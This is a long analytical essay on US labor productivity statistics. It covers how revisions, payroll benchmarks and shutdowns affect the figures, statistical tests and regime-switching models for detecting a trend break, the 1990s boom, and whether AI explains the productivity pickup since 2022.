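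Revisions in the first few months replace guesses with data. Later revisions often come from new methods and definitions, so they partly change what is being measured. In the 2026 update, for example, BEA planned to use the industry's payroll data to estimate how much investment advice consumers buy, instead of dividing spending by a price index. If advisers used AI to serve the same clients with fewer employees, this method could record the gain in productivity as a fall in output.

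These late changes are a particular problem for estimates of the trend. *Lessons From the Latest Data on U.S. Productivity* found that substantial revisions often come years after the first release. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) conclude that these revisions have made the current American trend more uncertain.

Still, revisions distort long averages much less than single quarters. When BEA raises its estimate of output in one quarter, it usually raises the neighboring quarters too. Average growth over several years changes only if the end of the period moves relative to the beginning:

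*change in average annual growth ≈ (% revision to the final level − % revision to the starting level) ÷ number of years*

If a revision raises output per hour by 1 percent at the end of a five-year period but does not change it at the start, average annual productivity growth rises by 0.2 percentage points.

### The payroll benchmark

Early job figures come from a survey of employers. The survey can't include firms that have just opened, so BLS forecasts how many jobs they have added. Every February it corrects the results with a near-complete count of jobs, drawn mostly from the unemployment insurance records that employers have to file. This correction is called the payroll benchmark.

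BLS compares the survey with the full count for March of the previous year. It spreads the difference evenly over the eleven months before that March and recalculates the months after it from the corrected March figure. BLS therefore revises most months twice, in successive Februaries.

The February 2026 benchmark revision cut job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The difference of 403,000 is about 0.25 percent of the country's almost 160 million payroll jobs. If hours were revised down in proportion and output stayed the same, the lower job count added about a quarter of a percentage point to measured productivity growth in 2025.

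The effect on the year to the second quarter of 2025 seems to have been larger, because the benchmark removed jobs from 2024 as well. In January 2026, before the benchmark, productivity growth over that year was 1.5 percent. By September it was 2.1 percent in the BLS table for the business sector, which differs from nonfarm business only by including farms. The benchmark was the only regular revision between those dates that went back that far, so it probably explains most of the increase.

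### The 2024 GDP revision and the boom of the 1990s

In September 2024 BEA revised several years of GDP data. According to the Cleveland Fed, the revision added 0.21 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth since the third quarter of 2019. Over almost five years, that made output per hour about 1 percent higher than previously estimated. The revision also raised growth in real pay per hour by 0.35 points a year.

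The data revision that September strengthened the evidence for a faster trend, though it did not change how productive firms actually were. The bank's economists use a statistical model to judge whether the economy is in a period of high or low growth. Until August 2024 the model had indicated low growth, even though productivity had grown quickly in 2023. With the revisions and one more quarter of data, the estimated chance of high growth was 41 percent.

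The figures for the boom of the late 1990s have changed too. In 1999 BEA began counting as output the software that firms write for their own use, which raised the level of GDP considerably but had little effect on growth rates. Revisions to hours were also larger than they have been since 2000, possibly because BLS was changing how it chose employers for its survey.

BEA's comprehensive revisions come in years ending in 3 or 8 and can redefine output for the whole history of the accounts. In the 2013 revision, BEA started to treat research and development, films and other artistic originals as investment. Glaser and colleagues calculate that this raised GDP in 2011 by 3.1 percent and productivity growth in 1995–2011 by 0.15 percentage points a year. Hardly any of the extra output came before 2003, so the new definition had little effect on the boom and more on the years after it.

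The boom still appears in the data after all these changes. When the Cleveland Fed's economists gave their model only the data available at the time, it detected faster growth by 1998 or 1999. Later data mainly moved the estimated start of that growth earlier.

### Shutdowns and strained agencies

The American government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025, and most of its statisticians stopped work. BLS published its first productivity estimate for the third quarter on January 8, 2026, about two months late, as The Productivity Institute noted. That was 100 days after the quarter ended, instead of the usual 40 or fewer. BEA replaced the GDP estimate due on December 19 with one published on January 22. Delays continued into spring, when BEA postponed an estimate for the fourth quarter from March 27 to April 9. By July the releases were back on schedule.

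Missing data are a more lasting problem than late data. BLS did not conduct its household survey for October 2025 and can't collect the answers now. It relies on that survey for the hours of self-employed people and for unpaid overtime, which are a small part of total hours.

A shortage of money also weakens the figures, but more slowly. In 2025 BLS stopped collecting consumer prices in three cities because it lacked the resources. Fewer prices make deflators less reliable. One example of an unreliable price index is the consumer price index for legal services, which BLS last published for September 2024. The unpublished values that BLS gave BEA afterward didn't meet BLS's own quality standards, and BEA found them erratic and decided to use producer prices instead. Detailed results from the Census Bureau's new business survey also arrived too late for the 2025 GDP update. A shortage of money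 may not have caused the problems with the legal services index or the survey, but both leave BEA with weaker evidence for now.

Revisions have also become a political issue. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of BLS hours after the agency cut its job estimates for the previous two months by 258,000. Large revisions are a normal result of publishing early, and they make the figures more accurate.

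### Britain and Ireland

Other countries also make large revisions. In September 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics raised its estimate of GDP at the end of 2021 from 1.2 percent below its pre-pandemic level two years earlier to 0.6 percent above it. That 1.8-point revision added 0.9 points a year to growth over the two years, several times the effect of the American revision of 2024. Britain has also had trouble measuring labor because so few people answer its main household survey.

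Ireland has recorded growth above Nordhaus's 20 percent threshold for a singularity. In March 2016 its Central Statistics Office reported that GDP had grown 7.8 percent in 2015, and in July it raised the figure to 26.3 percent. Multinational companies had moved patents and other assets to Ireland, so the output from those assets began to count toward Irish GDP, though the work of most Irish people had hardly changed. A single year of explosive growth in a small country is therefore weak evidence of a break in the trend. The United States is too large for a few companies to have such an effect.

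### The changes that revisions alone could create

How much growth revisions can create or erase depends on the length of the period:

| Period | Revision | Change in annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Average change within five years, for quarters in 2000–2015 | 1.6 points |
| One year | Year to the second quarter of 2025, as reported in August 2025 and September 2026 | About 0.8 points |
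| Almost 5 years | GDP revision of September 2024 | 0.2 points |
| 5.5 years | Revisions between August 2025 and September 2026 | About 0.3 points |
| 16 years | Comprehensive revision of 2013 | 0.15 points |

The figure for 5.5 years comes from comparing two BLS releases. In August 2025, BLS put productivity growth since the end of 2019 at 1.8 percent a year. Its September 2026 figures imply about 2.1 percent a year for the same period.

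Successive revisions can also push in the same direction. The 2024 revision and the later ones together raised estimated growth since 2019 by almost half a percentage point a year, which is most of the 0.7 points by which recent growth exceeds the 2007–2019 average. The newer figures use better data, so the revisions are no reason to dismiss the pickup, but someone reading the statistics in the summer of 2024 would have missed most of it.

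A change of less than about half a point in a five-year average could therefore come from revisions alone. For a single year, the margin is closer to a full point. A rise from the 1.5 percent baseline to an ordinary boom of 2.5 percent, if it lasted five years, would be too large for revisions to explain. But five-year growth first reported as 3.7 or 4.3 percent could still end up on either side of the 4 percent cutoff.

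## How many quarters of data would it take to recognize a real break?

A jump to explosive growth would be visible in the first quarterly release, but confirming that American productivity growth had risen by one percentage point could take 14 years. Small breaks take so long to confirm because quarterly growth is noisy. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a New York Fed article by Kahn and Rich, reports that the annualized rate was above 5 percent or below zero in 43 percent of quarters between 1947 and 2006.

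### The wait for breaks of different sizes

Suppose productivity has been growing 1.5 percent a year and the trend suddenly rises by *d* points. Averaging several quarters cancels part of the noise. The typical error in the average is *s* ÷ √*n*, where *n* is the number of quarters and *s* is the standard deviation of quarterly annualized growth, a measure of how widely single quarters scatter around their average. Statisticians commonly want a test that raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time and detects a real rise at least 80 percent of the time. Meeting both requirements takes:

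*number of quarters ≈ (2.49 × s ÷ d)²*

The first requirement sets the alarm 1.645 typical errors above the old trend. The second requires the new trend to be another 0.84 typical errors above the alarm, or 2.49 above the old trend.

Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, calculated a standard deviation of 4.19 points for 1948–73, 2.99 for 1974–95 and 2.53 for the years from 1996 to the early 2000s. Three points is therefore a reasonable assumption. The table also shows results for 2.5 points and for 3.6, roughly the figure for the whole period:

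| Rise in trend | New growth rate | Quarters if s = 2.5 | Quarters if s = 3 | Quarters if s = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.5% | 39 | 56 | 81 |
| 1.7 points | 3.2% | 14 | 20 | 28 |
| 2 points | 3.5% | 10 | 14 | 21 |
| 3 points | 4.5% | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 points | 6.5% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 points | 11.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 points | 29.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, over 20 quarters the typical error in the average is 0.67 points, so the test signals a break if average growth exceeds 2.6 percent. If the true trend is 3.2 percent, the average will exceed that threshold about four times in five.

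Fifty-six quarters is longer than the 1995–2004 boom. An ordinary technology boom that adds one percentage point to growth could therefore end before this test confirmed it.

Telling an unusually strong boom from an ordinary one is even harder. By the same formula, it would take 56 years to distinguish a 3.5 percent growth trend from a 3 percent one. The 3.5 percent cutoff for an ordinary boom can therefore apply only to the economy's actual average growth over a decade, because no one could measure the underlying trend that precisely. Two quarters would be enough to distinguish 10 percent growth from 3 percent.

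Even when growth in a single quarter is extreme, we still need to know what caused it. American GDP grew at an annualized rate of more than 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. Output was still below its level at the end of 2019, so that quarter would not count as explosive growth under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, which compares output with its earlier peak.

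### Why the real wait is longer

The formula assumes the old trend is known, but economists have to estimate that from noisy data too. If they estimate it from 22 years of data, the length of the 1974–95 period, the wait to confirm a one-point rise grows from 14 years to about 38. The wait for a 1.7-point rise grows only from 20 quarters (5 years) to 25 (just over 6 years).

The formula also assumes that each quarter's noise is independent of the last. In practice, productivity growth tends to fall at the start of a recession and jump early in a recovery, so several quarters in a row can be misleading in the same direction. A correlation of 0.2 between one quarter's noise and the next would make the wait 50 percent longer. Some measurement errors shorten the wait instead. If statisticians overstate output in one quarter only, they overstate growth in that quarter and understate it in the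 next, and the two errors cancel in the average.

Revisions are a harder problem because they often raise or lower several years of growth together. They can move a five-year average by up to half a percentage point, which is half the smallest rise in the table.

Analysts also check for a break every time new figures come out. A test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm has a much higher overall risk if repeated every quarter for ten years. The risk rises further if analysts choose the starting date after noticing several strong quarters.

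Finally, trend growth may rise gradually. If it climbed by half a percentage point a year, the test would need 24 quarters to detect the change, by which time growth would be 3 points above its old rate. A sudden jump of 3 points would take 7 quarters to detect. If growth climbed by 3 points a year, it would take more than nine years to reach an explosive rate of 30 percent, but the test would detect the change after about 7 quarters, when growth was still around 7 percent.

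Some of the uncertainty lasts for more than a decade. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, estimated how much economists learn about a given year's trend as more data arrive. For labor productivity, 26 percent of the original variance remained after 12 more years of data, so the margin of error was still about half as wide as at first. Data on growth in later years reduced the uncertainty somewhat more than corrections to the original figures did. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden also report that the Congressional Budget Office first put underlying TFP growth in 1999 at 1.3 percent and roughly doubled that estimate in 2021.

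### A model with two growth rates

James Kahn and Robert Rich tried to recognize breaks sooner by adding other evidence. In their regime-switching model, which the Cleveland Fed uses, the economy is always in either a low-growth or a high-growth state. The bank's version estimates the two growth rates from the data at 1.3 and 3.0 percent a year. In Kahn and Rich's original estimates, the chance of switching states was between 1 and 2 percent a quarter, so a state lasted about 16 to 23 years on average.

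Nobody can observe the state directly, so the model calculates the probability of high growth and updates it whenever new figures arrive. Suppose that probability is 20 percent and the noise in quarterly growth is 3 points. A reading of 5 percent is about 1.7 times as likely in the high-growth state as in the low-growth state, so it raises the probability to 30 percent. A reading of zero is only two-thirds as likely in the high-growth state, so it lowers the probability to 14 percent.

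Productivity figures alone would change the probability slowly. In a simplified version of the model, growth of exactly 3 percent every quarter would take three years to raise the probability from 5 to 50 percent, and about seven years to raise it to 90.

Kahn and Rich therefore added real hourly pay and consumption per hour worked, which should both share productivity's trend. If workers receive a constant share of income, their real hourly pay must grow as fast as output per hour in the long run. Households that expect their incomes to keep rising faster also spend more, so consumption per hour worked should follow the same trend. Short-term swings in the three series have partly different causes, so a rise in all three is more convincing than a rise in one. The model also uses hours worked, with their own trend removed, to help separate the business cycle from the long-run trend.

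Adding pay and consumption data made a large difference in identifying the 1990s boom. With data through mid-2002, Kahn and Rich put the probability of high growth at 97 percent. With only productivity and hours, the probability was about 50 percent, even though growth had been fast for more than five years. Pay data helped more than consumption data over the whole postwar period, but consumption gave the stronger signal of this boom. The series aren't fully independent, and a faulty price index could distort all of them at once.

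Kahn and Rich also tried adding stock prices, which should respond quickly when investors expect faster growth, but found them too volatile to help, even with hindsight.

### The model's record

The Cleveland Fed's economists say the model detected the 1997 speedup and the 2005 slowdown within about two years. When they tested it on the data available at the time, it detected the speedup by 1998 or 1999. For the slowdown, the probability of high growth had clearly fallen by August 2006 and was close to its final level a year later.

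The full record is less reassuring. The table combines several tests of the model:

| Latest data used | Probability of high growth at the time | Probability with later data |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 72% | 10% |
| 1986 | 82% | 8% |
| 1992 | 67% | 5% |
| End of 1998 | 69% | More than 95% |
| End of 1999 | More than 95% | More than 95% |
| November 2006 | More than 95% | Low, as growth had already slowed |
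| June 2011 | About 60% | About 10% |

The first five rows use revised data, so they probably make the model look more reliable than it would have been at the time. Even so, the false signal in 1986 was stronger than the correct one at the end of 1998. False alarms tended to come during economic recoveries, when productivity growth picks up for a while.

The 2005 slowdown is the most awkward case. In the third quarter of 2005, weak pay growth raised the model's estimated risk of low growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay upward, the risk fell below 5 percent, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the episode a brief false alarm. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) reports that the model's results changed again between June and August 2007, mainly because of further data revisions. They now indicated that growth had been slow since 2004, so the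 2005 warning had been correct.

But productivity seemed to surge in 2009, and by June 2011 the model's results were again inconclusive. A revision that August lowered estimated growth over the previous three years by more than half a percentage point, and the probability of low growth jumped from about 40 to 90 percent. The claim of detection within two years is fair if it means that a strong signal appeared, but it took about seven years for that signal to hold up through a recession, a recovery and several revisions.

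### The Foerster–Matthes model

The San Francisco Fed uses another two-state model, developed by Andrew Foerster and Christian Matthes. It uses data on productivity but not on pay or consumption. The bank's economists apply it to both labor productivity and utilization-adjusted TFP and compare the results.

With today's data, the model shows a high probability that the economy was in a high-growth state in the mid-1990s, whether it uses labor productivity or TFP. To test how much that result depends on hindsight, the economists reran the model without data after 1997. The probability of high growth was rising in 1996 and 1997, more for labor productivity than for TFP, but it was not conclusive for either. Because the test used revised figures, analysts at the time would have been even less certain.

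They see a similar pattern today and call it a reason for cautious optimism. The comparison is weaker than it seems because they chose a period when a rising probability correctly signaled a boom. Kahn and Rich's false alarms also began with rising probabilities. A fairer test would calculate how often a boom followed every such rise. Until someone does that, the bank's latest probabilities of 57 percent for labor productivity and 21 percent for TFP are weak evidence of a boom.

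The model's estimates can also remain uncertain long after a change. The San Francisco Fed's *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* estimated only about a 75 percent probability that the economy was in a low-growth state at the end of 2019, although growth had been slow since the mid-2000s.

### How people recognized the 1990s boom

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, suspected a productivity boom years before official figures showed one. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces the argument through transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates.

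In August 1992 the Fed's staff estimated trend productivity growth at 1 percent a year. Productivity was rising faster than that, but the economist David Stockton told the committee that this was normal early in a recovery. He recalled that in the early 1980s many people had mistaken a similar rise for an increase in the trend to 2 percent or more. In December Greenspan suggested that firms might be using their existing workers and equipment more fully, but that the trend might also have risen because companies finally had software that made good use of their computers.

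By December 1995 he was arguing for a technological change much more firmly, though he told the committee that it might take five to ten years to be sure. He had several reasons to distrust the official productivity figures:

- **Investment.** Companies were spending heavily on computers and software, and executives described large savings. In Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, gives the example of trucking companies that used GPS to cut the number of trips with empty trucks.
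- **Profits.** Company profits were rising quickly. If pay rises but prices don't, profit margins can hold up only if workers produce more per hour or other costs fall.
- **Services.** Official figures showed almost no productivity growth in services for twenty years, which he found hard to believe.

In 1996 Greenspan asked the Fed economists Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman to examine the figures industry by industry. They found that the official data showed productivity in unincorporated service businesses falling by about half a percent a year for two decades. Few people thought this plausible. Statisticians could measure those businesses' sales fairly well, so the error was most likely in the price indexes, which probably overstated inflation.

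Research on individual companies also supported him. In a 1993 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had studied several hundred large firms and estimated that each dollar of computer capital produced a gross return of 81 cents a year. Anderson and Kliesen found that the committee rarely discussed such work.

Greenspan persuaded his colleagues to hold off raising interest rates, even though standard models implied that fast growth and low unemployment would soon cause inflation. Alberto Musalem, who heads the St. Louis Fed, points out in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (2026) that the committee did not cut rates either until 1998, when it was responding to a financial crisis. He also notes that cheap imports, falling commodity prices and smaller budget deficits were helping to hold inflation down. Low inflation therefore did not prove that Greenspan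 was right about productivity.

Most other people took longer to change their minds:

| Who | When they raised their estimate of the trend |
|---|---|
| Greenspan | Raised the possibility in December 1992 and argued for it from late 1995 |
| Federal Reserve staff | To about 1.5 percent in May 1998 |
| Private forecasters in a regular survey | From 1.5 to about 2.5 percent in 2000 |
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | From 1.2 percent in early 1996 to 2.3 percent by 2001 |

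In June 2000, Greenspan said in *Improving our Understanding of Productivity* that people now generally accepted that productivity growth had improved. According to Kahn and Rich, broad agreement that the improvement would last did not come until the 2001 recession, when productivity kept growing although it usually weakens in a downturn.

This slowness may have been reasonable. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Growth* finds that a simple rule describes economists' long-run forecasts in both the 1970s and the 1990s extremely well. Under such a rule, forecasters change their estimate of the trend a little after each surprise, because most surprises turn out to be temporary.

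Greenspan's record is mixed too. He was right that the official figures were too low. The St. Louis Fed's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) shows that in September 1996 statisticians put average growth for 1989–95 at 0.89 percent a year, while today's figure is 1.51 percent. But 1.51 percent is still slow growth, and when he first suggested a faster trend in 1992, the boom was at least three years away. The Kahn–Rich model also gave one of its false alarms that year.

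Daly concludes that policymakers should talk to businesses and look for contradictions in detailed data, because companies experiment long before the results show up in national figures. This is sensible advice about where to look, but it doesn't provide a test for a real break. Executives were also enthusiastic about computers in the 1980s, and no one has counted how often such reports weren't followed by a boom. Greenspan's strongest evidence was the industry figures that couldn't all be right, because other people could check them.

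### Recognizing growth faster than any on record

A two-state model allows only for growth rates that the economy has already experienced. If productivity growth jumped to 10 percent, the simplified model that uses only productivity would raise the probability of high growth from 5 percent to more than 95 percent within four quarters. If growth jumped to 6 percent, this would take eight quarters. In both cases the model would correctly indicate a break, but it would still estimate the trend at 3 percent and attribute the rest of the growth to a temporary swing.

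Re-estimating the two growth rates would help only slowly, because the economy has already spent about 34 years since 1947 in the high-growth state. Adding three years of 10 percent growth would raise the average for that state only from 3 to about 3.6 percent.

Excluding extreme data can also make a real break harder to recognize. Productivity swung so wildly during the pandemic that the Cleveland Fed's economists estimate the two growth rates only from data up to the end of 2019. This reasonably keeps an unusual event from distorting the model, but the same precaution would exclude the first years of an unprecedented boom.

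Another kind of model lets the trend drift to any value, but usually assumes that it moves in small steps. Goto and colleagues use one for productivity, and *Following the Trend*, by Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, uses one for GDP. If the estimated trend moved a quarter of the way toward actual growth each year, a lasting jump in growth from 1.5 to 10 percent would bring the estimate to only 6.4 percent after three years. French (2001) found that the American TFP trend instead changes rarely and sometimes by a lot, as in 1973.

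A test for an unprecedented state would therefore need a third state with no fixed growth rate, covering anything from, say, 5 to 30 percent a year. Someone would also have to choose how likely that state was before seeing the data. History can't supply the number because the American economy has never been in such a state. For slower breaks, the choice makes a large difference. The table shows how many quarters of steady growth it would take to make the new state more likely than the old 3 percent state, with noise of 3 points and, for simplicity, a known new growth rate:

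| Initial probability of the new state | Quarters needed at 6% growth | Quarters needed at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 3 |

If growth were 10 percent, people who began with very different expectations would agree within a year that the trend had broken. At 6 percent, a skeptic could reasonably remain unconvinced for more than two years longer than an enthusiast. Publishing results for several starting probabilities of a break would show how much of a conclusion came from the data.

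The test would also have to allow for occasional extreme quarters, or the next pandemic would produce a false positive. Comparing output with its previous peak would rule out most rebounds. Checking which workers had lost their jobs would also help, because average output per hour rises when layoffs mainly affect people in less productive jobs.

Pay would be a less reliable guide than it was in the 1990s. Kahn and Rich's model assumes that pay and productivity grow together in the long run, but if AI replaced workers on a large scale, more income might go to the owners of machines. Productivity could then grow quickly while pay barely grew, and the pay data would lower the estimated probability of fast growth when that probability should be rising. An economist could replace pay with total income per hour worked, which includes profits.

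Researchers could run such a test on past data to measure how often it would have raised a false alarm, with 2020 as the hardest case. There has never been a real break of this kind, so they couldn't measure how quickly the test would detect one.

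## Is the American productivity pickup since 2022 a break, and is AI behind it?

American labor productivity has grown by 2.2 to 2.4 percent a year since 2022, compared with about 1.5 percent in the years before the pandemic. The increase is larger than data revisions alone normally cause, but too small and too recent to confirm as a lasting break. AI can't have started it, because it began before many businesses used generative AI. AI may be contributing now, though.

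### The latest growth figures

Measured productivity growth depends on the starting date. Chad Syverson, in the essay for the Economic Innovation Group, starts in mid-2022, after the pandemic's swings in productivity, and gets about 2.2 percent a year. Philip Luck directs the economics program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by CSIS, he puts growth since 2022 at 2.4 percent, up from 1.3 percent in 2013–2019. Batten gets 2.7 percent by starting in early 2023 and stopping in the third quarter of 2025, one of the strongest quarters of the period. Measuring from the end of 2019 avoids starting at a low point and gives 2.2 percent.

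Productivity grew at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. According to Times of Oman, output rose 3.7 percent while hours worked rose 0.1 percent. The productivity figure is preliminary and will probably go up. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) gives the first estimate of GDP growth for the quarter as 3.4 percent, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis has since raised it to 4.3 percent. If all the extra output came from nonfarm business and the estimate of hours stayed the same, productivity growth would be about 4.8 percent.

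Growth over the year to the third quarter was 2.1 percent, or about 2.4 percent with that extra output. The BLS tables and the latest release show that the year-on-year rate has stayed between 2.0 and 3.3 percent since the start of 2024 and was highest at the beginning of that period. In an economy on its way to explosive growth, the rate should rise from year to year.

The same tables show much stronger growth among nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP. Their productivity grew 2.9 percent in 2025 and 3.7 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026. A single year above 3.5 percent in half of the economy is not a sign of a record boom. Manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.5 percent a year since the end of 2019, so the pickup seems to have little to do with factories.

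Total factor productivity (TFP) has also sped up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compares the current business cycle with the previous one:

| Private nonfarm business, % a year | 2007–2019 | 2019–2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.1 | 2.7 | +0.6 |
| Hours worked | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Labor productivity | 1.5 | 2.2 | +0.7 |
| Capital per hour | 1.8 | 2.2 | +0.4 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |

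By this comparison, TFP accounts for more than half of the increase in labor productivity growth. With a capital share of 40 percent, the extra 0.4 points of growth in capital per hour adds less than 0.2 points.

TFP growth fell from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, even though more businesses were using AI. The San Francisco Fed's utilization-adjusted TFP, which removes the effect of working existing people and machines harder, grew 0.07 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS. By this measure, almost all of that year's productivity growth came from more capital, better-trained workers or more intensive use of both, though the series varies too much for one year to establish a trend.

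### Whether the pickup passes the tests for a break

Over the 17 quarters from mid-2022 to the third quarter of 2026, average growth would have to exceed 2.7 percent to pass a test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, assuming a baseline of 1.5 percent and noise of 3 points. Neither Syverson's figure nor Luck's is that high.

Quarterly growth has varied less than usual since the start of 2024, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If that were the normal amount of noise, the threshold would drop to 2.3 percent, so Luck's 2.4 percent would pass and Syverson's 2.2 percent would fail. Both estimates are within 0.1 points of the threshold, so passing would be weak evidence of a break, especially since economists chose the starting date after seeing growth pick up. If the trend really has risen by 0.7 points, the standard test would need about 28 years of data to detect it reliably,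 or 11 years with the lower level of noise.

The regime-switching models, which estimate the chance that the economy is in a high-growth state, are similarly inconclusive. The Cleveland Fed's model put the chance at 41 percent after the data revisions of September 2024. The San Francisco Fed's estimates, published in May 2026 using data through the end of 2025, were 57 percent based on labor productivity and 21 percent based on utilization-adjusted TFP.

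In a rough calculation using the Cleveland model's two growth rates and noise of 3 percentage points, the probability of high growth starts 2026 at 57 percent and is 57 percent again after the third quarter. The weak first quarter lowers it, the second barely changes it, and the third brings it back up. If BLS revises third-quarter productivity growth up to 4.8 percent, the probability rises to 63 percent.

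Pay growth does not confirm the pickup either. Real hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent over the year to the third quarter, less than half as much as productivity. Workers' share of output was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the Cleveland Fed's model, slow pay growth would be evidence against a high-growth state, but Nordhaus lists a falling workers' share as one sign of an approaching singularity.

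### The argument that AI is already raising productivity

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 2026 that the gains from AI had begun to appear in the national figures. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025. He and others who see an effect also point to information industries, where output has risen while employment has fallen.

Official productivity growth for 2025 is now lower than Brynjolfsson's figure. According to BLS's August tables, average productivity was 2.1 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024. Productivity in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 percent higher than a year earlier, which is closer to his estimate. But growth had been 3.0 percent in 2024, so it slowed in the year he considered evidence of a takeoff.

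The wider gap between output and hours is better established. It grew after the payroll benchmark, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left its output estimates unchanged. In August, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, noted that businesses were getting more from roughly the same amount of labor and interpreted the gap as a sign of lasting change. It listed greater efficiency, better matching of workers to jobs and early effects of AI as possible causes. However, employees can also work harder within the same hours, which would raise output per hour only for as long as they kept it up.

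Falling employment in information industries could reflect AI, since programmers and writers were among the first to use the new tools. It could also reflect a correction for overhiring, since many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut staff later. Distinguishing the two explanations would require data on whether companies that adopted AI reduced their staffing per unit of output more than similar companies that didn't.

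The timing rules out AI as the original cause of the pickup. Productivity began to rise faster in mid-2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Syverson notes that AI investment was still small relative to the economy at that point. He points to another possible cause, a burst of job changes and new businesses as the country emerged from the pandemic. The burst coincided with the start of the faster growth and may have moved people into more productive work.

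That burst of job changes seems to have ended. Nicole Cervi, a Wells Fargo economist, told Marketplace in November 2026 that few people were changing jobs and that this might be holding productivity back. If job changes started the pickup, something else may be sustaining it. AI is a natural candidate, and Syverson writes that this explanation becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts. But this is an argument by elimination, and there are several other possible explanations.

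### Slower growth in hours

Luck makes the most detailed case against an AI boom. He starts with the slowdown in hours. Annual growth in labor input was about 1.3 percentage points lower through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output grew at almost the same rate. New technology could have reduced the need for labor, but growth in capital also slowed, and he argues that it should have risen if firms were investing heavily in labor-saving equipment.

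Luck then compares the pickup with earlier ones. During the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5 percent a year, up from a norm of 3 percent, and productivity rose with it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, productivity rose because firms cut hours faster than output. He concludes that recent growth resembles that of 2009 more than that of the 1990s.

The comparison with 2009 is overstated. Luck writes that hours are falling, but according to the BLS, they fell 0.1 percent in 2024 and rose 0.4 percent in 2025. Output has kept growing by 2.5 to 3 percent a year. The output growth of the 1990s is also hard to match, because the workforce was growing much faster then. If productivity grew 2.9 percent a year, as in that boom, and hours grew 0.4 percent, output would grow only 3.3 percent. An equally strong productivity boom today could not produce 5 percent output growth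 unless many more people started working.

His baseline of 2013 to 2019 is also a problem, because the economy was recovering from a deep recession and hours were rising so quickly that their growth in almost any later period would look slow. The official comparison of whole business cycles gives nearly the opposite result, with output growth up by 0.6 percentage points and growth in hours down by only 0.1. But the earlier cycle includes the 2008–2009 recession, which lowered its average output growth. Neither comparison can settle how much of the productivity pickup came from slower growth in hours.

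A simpler reason hours might grow slowly is that the labor force itself was growing slowly, as Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace. When fewer people join the workforce and investment doesn't slow, each worker has more equipment. With a capital share of 40 percent, a 1.3-point slowdown in hours growth would add about 0.5 points a year to labor productivity growth without any new technology. That is almost half of the increase Luck reports. Growth in capital did slow somewhat, so the true contribution is probably smaller. The effect would also fade as firms adjusted their investment to slower workforce growth.

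### Did firms simply release workers they no longer needed?

Luck thinks the main cause was the end of labor hoarding, which is when firms keep more workers than they need so they won't have to hire and train new ones later. In his account, firms kept too many people in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover faster than it did, and they have since let staffing shrink relative to output. This speeds up productivity growth for only a few years, so it would be a one-time gain in the level of output per hour.

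He tested this by comparing how many excess workers each industry had kept through 2021 with how much its growth in hours slowed from 2022 on. Growth in hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most excess workers, and the relationship was statistically significant. He then repeated the test with six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six predicted where growth in hours would slow or where productivity would accelerate through 2024. When he put hoarding and AI exposure in the same regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant, hoarding still predicted the slowdown in hours and AI exposure did not.

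This is useful evidence that AI didn't cause the early part of the pickup. It is much weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, because the detailed industry data ended in 2024. Luck says the test can rule out only effects large enough to affect whole industries by that year.

The evidence for hoarding has gaps too. If an industry had unusually many workers in 2021 for almost any reason, including an error in the data, its hours would probably have grown more slowly afterward. The published result also links hoarding to slower growth in hours, not directly to faster productivity growth. If an industry cut staff because it had fewer customers, its productivity may not have risen.

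A larger problem is that hoarding can't easily explain growth over the whole period since 2019. Excess staff lower output per hour, and letting them go brings it back to where it would have been. But if productivity had grown 1.5 percent a year since the end of 2019, it would now be almost 5 percent lower than it is. The release of hoarded workers could explain that gap only if firms were overstaffed before the pandemic or are unusually short of staff now. Hoarding better explains why growth was uneven, with a weak 2022 and strong years after it, than why the average was higher.

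The cause of the pickup matters for public finances. Luck calculates that if the part that came from slower growth in labor disappeared, federal borrowing over ten years would be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecast. By the Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb, 0.1 points of productivity growth are worth about $300 billion over a decade, so his figure corresponds to a loss of roughly 0.7 points a year. The Office attributes only about 0.1 points to AI, so most of the $2.2 trillion depends on whether its forecast assumes that the rest of the pickup will last.

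### Have the industries that use AI improved most?

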